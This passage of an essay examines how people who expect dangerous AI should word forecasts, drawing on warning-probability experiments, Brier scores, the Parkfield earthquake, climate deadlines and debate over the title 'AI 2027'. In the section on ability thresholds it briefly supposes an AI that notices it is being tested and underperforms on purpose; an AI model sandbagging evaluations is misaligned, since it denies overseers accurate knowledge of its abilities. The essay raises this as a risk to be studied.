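A probability can also make people less cautious. In the earlier version of the task, salting was worthwhile at a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, but students who saw the probability salted less often in that range than students who saw only a temperature. They seem to have felt that a chance of about one in five did not justify paying for salt. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe could get the same reaction, keeping her credibility but failing to persuade people to prepare.

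### Tornado warnings with numbers

Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave 489 students a more complicated task in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*. Each student faced 40 simulated storms and received seven updates on each. Students lost between 303 and 447 points for taking shelter, depending on how long they had waited, and 1,500 if a tornado caught them. Some students saw only the usual watches and warnings, while others saw a percentage, a range of percentages, a colour, or a colour with a range.

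Students who saw the percentage chance of a tornado made better decisions than those who saw watches and warnings. They also judged the danger more accurately, although they still overestimated it. When the real chance was between 25% and 40%, their estimates were too high by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 34 for the watch-and-warning group. The percentage group reported more trust than any other group, but its lead over the watch-and-warning group could have been due to chance.

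The percentage group took shelter from 26% of the storms and the watch-and-warning group from 37%. The percentage group made better decisions in this game because the other group often paid for shelter it did not need. Most of the students had probably never experienced a tornado, though, and they were risking only points and a small cash bonus.

In two experiments reported in *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024), people trusted warnings with probabilities more than the plain outline that the National Weather Service draws around a threatened area. When the outline was drawn at a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made more correct decisions at high probabilities but fewer at low ones, and did no better overall. When it was drawn at a chance of about 30%, they did better.

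*The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, had less encouraging results. The 347 participants lived in the South and Midwest, and nearly all had experienced a tornado or a tornado warning. Half saw the traditional solid red warning area, and half saw a map coloured by probability. Everyone saw three warnings, which placed them near the beginning of the warned area, then in the middle, then at the far end.

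At the first location, people with the probability map thought a tornado was more likely to hit them than people with the red area did (6.50 against 5.58 on a seven-point scale). At the third, they thought it was less likely (3.50 against 4.70). Averaged over all three locations, they were less inclined to take immediate action. Fields found no significant difference in how clear, sufficient or accurate people thought the warnings were, how much mental effort they required, or how numb people felt towards them.

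Fields says the probability map's effect declined with repeated exposure. But each new warning also put people farther from the greatest danger, so they may have been reading the map correctly. Participants never learned whether a tornado had come, so the thesis did not test how people react to false alarms. Fields also reports that people who were more tired of warnings trusted forecasters more. But the question asked whether repeated false alarms made them trust forecasters less, so unless Fields reversed the scores, the people who were more tired of warnings trusted forecasters less.

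### When the outcome looks wrong

Whether an expert states a probability as a word or a number can affect how people judge her afterwards. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to imagine an erupting volcano near a capital city. A volcanologist said that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, that there was a 20% likelihood of this, or both. The lava then travelled farther. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after they learned the outcome.

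The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. Putting the number in brackets after the word was significantly worse than giving only the number. In further experiments, a range such as 10–30% protected the expert's credibility about as well as a single figure. The word does worse partly because people hear "unlikely" as "impossible". In related studies, people saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart.

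The volcanologist had failed to warn people clearly enough about something that happened. An AI expert who called AGI by 2028 unlikely would be in the same position if it arrived by then. Someone whose AI warning does not come true has the opposite problem.

In the first experiment in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 people imagined asking a financial adviser whether a company's shares would rise substantially. The adviser called this "unlikely" or "likely," or gave it about a 20% or 70% chance. Participants imagined following the forecast, learned what the shares had done and rated the adviser.

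| Adviser's forecast | Shares rise | Shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or 20% | The number keeps more credibility | The word keeps more credibility |
| "Likely" or 70% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Collins and Mandel attribute this to the outcome each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" makes people think of the shares not rising and sounds like advice not to buy them, while "a 20% chance" makes people think of the shares rising. So when the shares fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" seemed more right, though both had made roughly the same forecast.

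If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance will be in the same position as the adviser who said 20% before the shares fell. Judging by this experiment, she would have kept more credibility if she had called it "unlikely" instead. But few people would have heard that as a warning, so it would probably also have been the wording least likely to make anyone prepare.

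Saying "70%" would not have protected the forecaster any better than saying "likely". Collins and Mandel point out that an earlier paper by Jenkins and colleagues, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, also found no significant difference between numbers and words when a "likely" event failed to happen. This is reassuring in a way, because a confident forecaster who is wrong should lose trust however she phrased the forecast.

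### The wrong side of 50%

Collins and Mandel called the 20% forecast accurate if the shares fell and inaccurate if they rose. They needed a short label for their experiment, but many people often judge forecasts this way, treating anything above 50% as a yes and anything below it as a no. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and Dan Gardner call this the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, people say she was wrong, although three in ten such days should be dry.

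Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 48% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 54% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. People who read a probability above 50% as a yes and one below 50% as a no will say she was right if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, and wrong if it still hasn't arrived a year later. Yet she was almost equally unsure about both dates. Her median date easily turns into a deadline because it is when her forecast crosses 50%.

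Mistaking a probability for a yes or no should help a forecaster who gives a low one, because 20% counts as a no and she should look right if the year passes without the event. Often she won't, because people remember a warning as a claim that something will happen, as the villagers do in Woods's parable. They may say she cried wolf if nothing happens, and that she hadn't expected the event if it does.

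### How to score a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, has no cut-off at 50%. For one event, it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
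|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

When an event fails to happen, a forecast of 90% scores about twenty times as badly as a forecast of 20%. Forecasters also do best, on average, by saying what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 20% likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. That score worsens to about 0.65 if she says 90% to get attention, and to 0.20 if she says 0% for fear of looking foolish.

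The score does not depend on how much is at stake. It penalises forecasters equally for underestimating the probability of a disaster that happens and for overestimating the probability of one that doesn't, though the first mistake might lead to far more deaths. It can therefore help people decide whose probabilities to believe, but not how to act on them.

A single score is also very weak evidence of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events she calls 20% likely will happen. After one event, that share can only be 0% or 100%, so it can't match her forecast. Ten events are also too few. If they are independent and each really has a 20% chance, there is an 11% chance that none will happen, compared with 60% if each has only a 5% chance. If none happened, there would be good reason to suspect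 that her probabilities were too high, but she could still have been unlucky.

A well-calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Over many days, her Brier score would average 0.21, and a colleague who could tell wet days from dry ones would get a better (lower) score.

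Grace wants people to score the track records of individuals and movements instead of denouncing everyone who feared something that did not happen. A forecaster who keeps giving a 90% chance to emergencies that don't happen will soon have a terrible score, but one who says 5% and is roughly right will keep a good score through many years without an emergency.

One of Grace's readers thought forecasters could protect themselves by giving no timetable, since nobody could then prove them wrong. Another replied that listeners consider people who make only vague predictions useless and never come to trust them. Under Grace's proposal, a warning with no date or probability would get no score, so its author could not build a good record.

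Scoring a movement would be harder than scoring a person. Nobody keeps an official list of the AI safety movement's predictions, so critics could choose the worst ones and supporters the best. A fair scorer would have to decide which forecasts to include before looking at the outcomes. Most forecasts that anyone could score soon would also be about what AI can do, not whether it will turn against people.

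### The earthquake that came eleven years late

Seismologists have faced a similar problem at Parkfield, a tiny California town on the San Andreas Fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted that the next would come in about 1988. The Survey announced a 95% chance that it would happen by 1993, and scientists filled the area with instruments to record it.

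In October 1992, after a smaller earthquake, the Survey warned of a 37% chance that the expected one would follow within 72 hours. It did not come in that time or by the end of 1993. It came on 28 September 2004.

The 95% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. Someone who assumed that Parkfield's earthquakes came at random, once every 22 years on average, would have given about a 30% chance of one in the eight years from 1985 and scored 0.09. After 1993, with no earthquake, a listener who had started out thinking both views equally likely should have used Bayes' rule to lower the chance that the Survey's view was right to about 7%.

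The forecasters had been too confident in a pattern based on six earthquakes. The gaps between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which don't look regular enough to support such a narrow forecast. Bakun and Lindh accounted for the irregularity by treating the 1934 earthquake as if it had come about ten years early. In 1993 the geophysicist James Savage argued that they had paid too little attention to other explanations of the same record.

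The failure damaged the credibility of earthquake prediction more than that of the forecasters. Sceptics still cite Parkfield as evidence that nobody can predict when an earthquake will strike. But official reviewers recommended that the monitoring continue after 1993, and the instruments were still running when the earthquake came. It was about as large as the forecasters had expected and broke roughly the same part of the fault. Bakun, as lead author, published a paper on its lessons in *Nature* the following year. It is harder to say whether local residents trusted the Survey less.

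Stating a probability did not protect the Parkfield forecasters, because 95% left them almost no excuse when the earthquake did not come on time. Explaining their reasoning probably did help, because other scientists could see that the timing had failed but the expected place and size still looked sound. Unlike AI forecasters, they were also predicting a kind of event that had already happened six times, so hardly anyone doubted that it would happen again.

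### One event, years away

These experiments give AI forecasters a modest reason to attach a probability to a date. Including a probability helped people make better decisions in most of the tests and often made them trust the forecast a little more. But the students salting roads saw a probability every night and soon found out whether the roads had frozen. People who hear an AI timeline may wait years for the outcome, and they will see it only once. They can't learn from experience that the forecaster's 20% means one time in five, so the probability will probably help them less than it helped people in the laboratory.

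A probability also protects a forecaster only if people hear it and remember it. For readers who knew *AI 2027* only from headlines, it might as well have given no probabilities.

A probability is therefore likely to protect a forecaster best among people who read the original forecast and keep a record of it, such as other forecasters, researchers and some officials. She may only be able to show everyone else afterwards what she said. That is still better than giving only a date, provided the probability was low. If she said 90%, the written record will make her mistake harder to deny, as it did at Parkfield.

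## How should someone who expects dangerous AI soon say so?

A forecaster must decide whether to name a date, what probability to attach to it, how confident to sound and what to ask people to do. People who worry about AI have made six main proposals. Their merits depend on whether dangerous AI arrives in, say, 2028, before governments have prepared, or in 2045, after many quiet years.

| Proposal | If the danger comes in 2028 | If it comes in 2045 |
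|---|---|---|
| State the full forecast with its uncertainty | People may have taken a low probability as permission to wait | The forecaster can show that she never promised an early date |
| Argue from the unsolved problem, not a date | Officials may have put it behind more urgent business | She has no missed date to explain |
| Plan for an early arrival without predicting one | Some plans exist, but they may be too modest | Some of the preparation was premature |
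| Act when AI reaches a measured ability | Tests may detect the ability too late | Nobody restricts AI before it is dangerous |
| Agree on a date to reconsider | The date makes no difference | People may relax too soon |
| Speak with confidence | People may act in time | Later warnings may be harder to believe |

### State the whole forecast

In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh advised his colleagues to tell the public that nobody knew when AI would be able to threaten human existence, and that it would quite likely take more than ten years. He said they should explain that the threat was still worth discussing, because it might come sooner and because the problems needed far more work than they were getting. He also warned them not to gloat about winning the public debate, since they might lose it again within five years.

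The writer who searched for failed predictions wanted forecasters to emphasise their uncertainty rather than just admit it. She thought that anyone who proposed strict rules should explain that the rules guarded against a catastrophe that was possible but not certain. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* similarly missed the years before ChatGPT. The commenter recalled that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, were then more comfortable stressing their uncertainty while still defending safety work as a good bet.

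Kokotajlo and Lifland have come close to following this advice. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists their old forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The two earliest dates are rough, because at the time he had given only his chance of AGI by 2040. Over the whole record, his median moved earlier by about 40 years and then back by three or four, but someone who looks only at 2025 sees just the move back. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project also invited readers to predict that year's test scores, company revenues and public opinion, so other people have forecasts they can check within months.

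The newspapers mixed up the two men's figures even though, as Lifland told Filan, a label beside the graphs gave his name. The team then made Kokotajlo's figures the default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. A forecaster should probably assume that most people will see only the number at the top of the page, and choose that number carefully.

People who understand a forecaster's probability may still not respond as she hopes. One reader of the essay on failed predictions complained that many people would happily go ahead with superintelligence if there were "only" a 10% chance of extinction. Another reader replied that those people might have different values, such as caring less about the distant future. If so, a clearer forecast wouldn't change their minds.

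### Leave the date out

Russell prefers to argue from the problem itself. In his interview with Lovely for MIT Technology Review, he imagined an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067 and said nobody would ask to be reminded in 2066. We don't know how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent AI, so it makes sense to start early.

The asteroid comparison is a good answer to people who say that AGI is too far away to matter. It doesn't answer people who doubt that AGI would be dangerous, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can do the same for AI.

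*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from weaker assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually and says it is reasonable to give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. The stakes are very high because we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards. Five years without superintelligence would hardly count against someone who had claimed only this much. But such a small chance justifies research more easily than an expensive halt.

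Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks further estimates of when AGI will arrive change little. She wants an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue, and she says this request makes sense under a wide range of timelines. She thinks a plan is too fragile if every new forecast upsets it. She has seen people abandon projects that might have worked but would not have reached their full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and worse. They seemed to think work had no value unless they finished it by their median date for AGI. That is a mistake even on their own forecast, which gives AGI a 50% chance of coming later.

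A reader agreed with Elmore that people plan too much around a single year, but thought she was wrong to suppose that everyone already knew enough. The reader said that most people, including many who may have to make the important decisions, don't expect very powerful AI within ten years, and that evidence-based forecasts had already persuaded some in government to pay attention. Elmore replied that timelines create panic and tempt people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

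Her proposal depends on timing more than she acknowledges. A pause that began two years before AI became dangerous would give researchers time when they most needed it. One that began 30 years before would delay useful medicines for much longer, and governments would find it harder to keep enforcing it.

When someone refuses to give a date, people can still infer one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Yudkowsky rejected her method and said that neither of them knew the date, but when pressed, he said hers was too late. A critic later argued that he had implied a forecast of his own, citing his bet with Caplan about 2030, a tweet suggesting that young children might not live to see kindergarten, and his scorn for people who had believed in 2050. The critic gave close to even odds that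 AI able to destroy humanity would come after 2037. In that case, Yudkowsky's implied forecast would turn out worse than Cotra's explicit one.

The critic was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say something wrong. That is true, but Yudkowsky had admitted in 2021 that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. He might have been better off publishing a wide range of dates, because critics would then have had to judge him by his own numbers.

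### Prepare for an early arrival without predicting it

The writer who searched for failed predictions suggested, less confidently, that people should forecast less and plan more. If AI might be able to take over by 2027, they could promote policies that would work in that case, while admitting that it might take much longer. She thought the right plan for 2027 would differ from the right plan for 2040, but probably not from the one for 2028. If she is right, planners need only a rough date, so they can make fewer exact forecasts that might later fail.

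Policies that people can agree on without a forecast may be too weak if powerful AI arrives early. One writer on AI policy listed measures that would be worth taking whether it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040, such as investing in chip factories and electricity and helping AI companies protect their systems from theft. But the writer was increasingly worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough if it did.

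Planning only for early arrival can also leave useful projects unfunded. According to a reply to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, if every funder supports the projects that would help most if AGI came within ten years, a project that would help in 30 years but not in ten gets no money, even if the funders are right about which dates are most likely.

The AI Futures Project has moved from predicting towards planning. Its 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal, not a prediction. But its title also contains a year, and people who read only the title of *AI 2027* may take 2040 as the new predicted date of catastrophe.

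### Wait for an ability instead of a year

A rule can take effect when AI gains a particular ability, whenever that happens. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. A model crosses it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

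Such a rule doesn't require anyone to guess a date, so nobody looks foolish if the ability takes 20 years to appear. But if it appears in 2028, the rule could easily take effect too late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at five times the old speed before it was sure that it had crossed the line. It might recognise a superhuman research scientist sooner, but there is no standard test for that, and an AI that realised it was being tested might do badly on purpose.

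OpenAI also judges its own models, and the framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition could weaken the rule when it is most needed. A threshold can also flag harmless models. The Future Society's threshold was based on the amount of computing used, which is only a rough guide to ability, and companies had already released harmless models above it when the organisation proposed it.

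### Agree on a date to reconsider

*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes something like a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. Under this proposal, if life in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people focused on doom should pause and seriously reconsider. The essay treats AI as a real concern but suggests that some of the dread may come from older emotional distress, which would always lead a person to find new reasons to think disaster was near. It also criticizes people in this community for trying to frighten others into action for about 20 years, with doubtful results and a good deal of exhaustion.

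Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong year. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and about 80% of the forecasts on record gave no reason to expect anything terrible by 2028. The essay's writer had not known this. The writer had heard almost nothing but worry about the next few years, and admitted not having engaged with people's actual predictions. If someone who had been in the community since 2011 had this impression, the general public probably has it too.

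Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034 instead. AI has improved partly because companies have spent far more on computing each year, and the reader expected that growth to slow substantially by about 2030. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, progress should slow, which would be a reason to expect a longer wait. That is a better test than whether life still feels normal. One contributor objected to working frantically now and relaxing in 2028, which seemed "exactly the wrong policy" if the danger was getting closer. The contributor thought it would make more sense to relax now and save some energy.

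A date can also settle only part of the argument. One reader pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence for longer timelines, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be once it arrived. Building one to find out would mean taking the very risk in question. The reader named two earlier signs that would be reassuring. The most capable systems might need so much computing power that people would have time to adapt to them, or research might slow down even though AI was writing much of the code. People who set a review date could agree on such signs in advance, which would make it harder to explain away the outcome.

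### Speak with confidence

One reader of the essay on failed predictions rejected its advice to emphasise uncertainty. The reader argued that politicians rarely take urgent action if everyone calling for it hedges, and that overconfidence damages credibility only with technical experts, who matter less than the public and the government. On this view, short public messages could sound confident, and anyone who wanted the details could read further.

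The events of 2026 are evidence against this, because Coxon and Hubinger both hedged their warnings and senators from both parties still responded. Congress passed no law, but a more confident warning would not have removed the fear of losing to China. Experts are also probably not the only ones who hold failed predictions against people. Sacks and Krishnan were making policy in the White House when they cited GPT-5 to discredit the "doomers".

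Another commenter put the chance of doom from superintelligence at around 90% and was willing to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived. Someone who believes the chance is that high should say so. But if Toner is right about spillover, people who gave lower figures or later dates would also lose some credibility.

A confident warning can also persuade people that further work is useless. In August 2025, according to *the ai doomers are getting doomier*, Soares said "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. If dangerous AI arrives in 2045, people will have had 20 more years to work on those safeguards, but anyone who took him literally might have given up.

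### Was "AI 2027" a bad title?

Yudkowsky made the harshest criticism of the title *AI 2027*. He wrote that it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, to the detriment of "more cooperative actors". He added that he had long told people to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs, but had said nothing about the title at the time because he didn't expect objecting to have any effect.

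Kokotajlo was surprised, because his team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky noted that he may have made an error here. The team had chosen the name by survey. Kokotajlo's own favourites were "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and in hindsight he thought only the last would have been better. But its proposed web address still contained the year, and another commenter objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like.

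Habryka defended the title "AI 2027" on principle. He argued that people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can "stand corrected" if it doesn't happen. This is a good argument for a title that gives a real forecast. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were both later than 2027 when the scenario came out. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be weaker evidence against their forecasts than the title suggests, and they will have to explain why to people who may think they are making excuses.

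The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the timelines in "AI 2027" were too aggressive, but he told the team not to worry about the title. He said nobody will hold it against them if, by the end of 2027, AI has advanced so far that nobody still expects it to remain a normal technology. If it hasn't, he said, calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

The year in the scenario's name may have drawn some attention to it. Lifland told Filan that the response was definitely larger than his team's median expectation, and perhaps at his own 90th percentile. He believed the name was one reason so many people focused on the date, which the team hadn't fully anticipated. He was pleased that many now thought AGI could come quickly, but some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. It's impossible to say how many readers the year attracted, because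 the scenario also had an elaborate website and Alexander's help with the writing.

### Deadlines for the climate

Climate campaigners had a similar argument a few years earlier. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that to limit global warming to 1.5°C, countries would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Newspapers turned this into "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe, and protesters adopted the phrase.

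In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama and colleagues (2019) worried that people would become cynical if the deadline passed without an obvious disaster, or would decide that it was too late to act. They also worried that panic might make risky measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, more attractive. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. Myles Allen, who helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters that year to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He wrote that bad things were already happening and that every half a degree mattered.

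The case for deadlines is that governments can't plan without them. In June 2019 Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal target, which lets voters and courts ask whether the country is on course. A target like this sets a date for finishing a job without predicting that disaster will strike on that day.

The public easily confuses a deadline for preventing a disaster with a predicted date for the disaster itself. In 2018 the Swedish campaigner Greta Thunberg shared a claim that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels over the next five years. In 2023 critics mocked her because humanity was still there, although five years was the time the claim gave people to act. Tegmark's two-year warning may be mocked in the same way in August 2027.

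Climate campaigners have an advantage over people who warn about AI, because warming is gradual and anyone can measure it. If the world misses a target of 1.5°C, it still has a good reason to stop at 1.6°C. People might lose control of AI much more abruptly. Lifland told Filan that in the *AI 2027* scenario the point of no return comes in late 2027, more than two years before the AIs kill anyone. AI may therefore have a real deadline, and people might pass it without noticing.

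### The cost of waiting for proof

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for everyone to agree will wait too long. He described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without looking foolish, and that nothing would do this for AGI.

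He expected even the experts to be surprised. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, three years before he produced one.

These examples show that danger can be close when experts think it is far off. They give no reason to think it is close now, since there was no alarm in 1957 either. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fits Yudkowsky's argument only in part. It gave many people in the industry enough confidence to call publicly for a slowdown, but Congress and the White House did not agree that there was an emergency.

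Keeping quiet until the evidence improves is therefore a gamble too. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a confident warning today would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if dangerous AI arrives by 2030. If it arrives later, the warning will have looked false for years, and the lost trust will raise the chance of catastrophe by 2 points. A more hedged warning would achieve a little less in the early case, 4 points, but do much less damage in the late one, half a point. If e is the chance that dangerous AI arrives early, the expected benefits are:

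confident warning = 5e − 2(1 − e)

hedged warning = 4e − 0.5(1 − e)

Silence has a benefit of zero. On these figures, silence is best if e is below about 11%, a hedged warning between 11% and 60%, and a confident one above 60%. Nobody has measured the real effects for AI, and different figures would move both boundaries. But people who disagree about the date should also expect to disagree about tone. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, so he had good reason to hedge. Someone who is almost sure it will arrive by 2030 has much less reason to protect a reputation for later.
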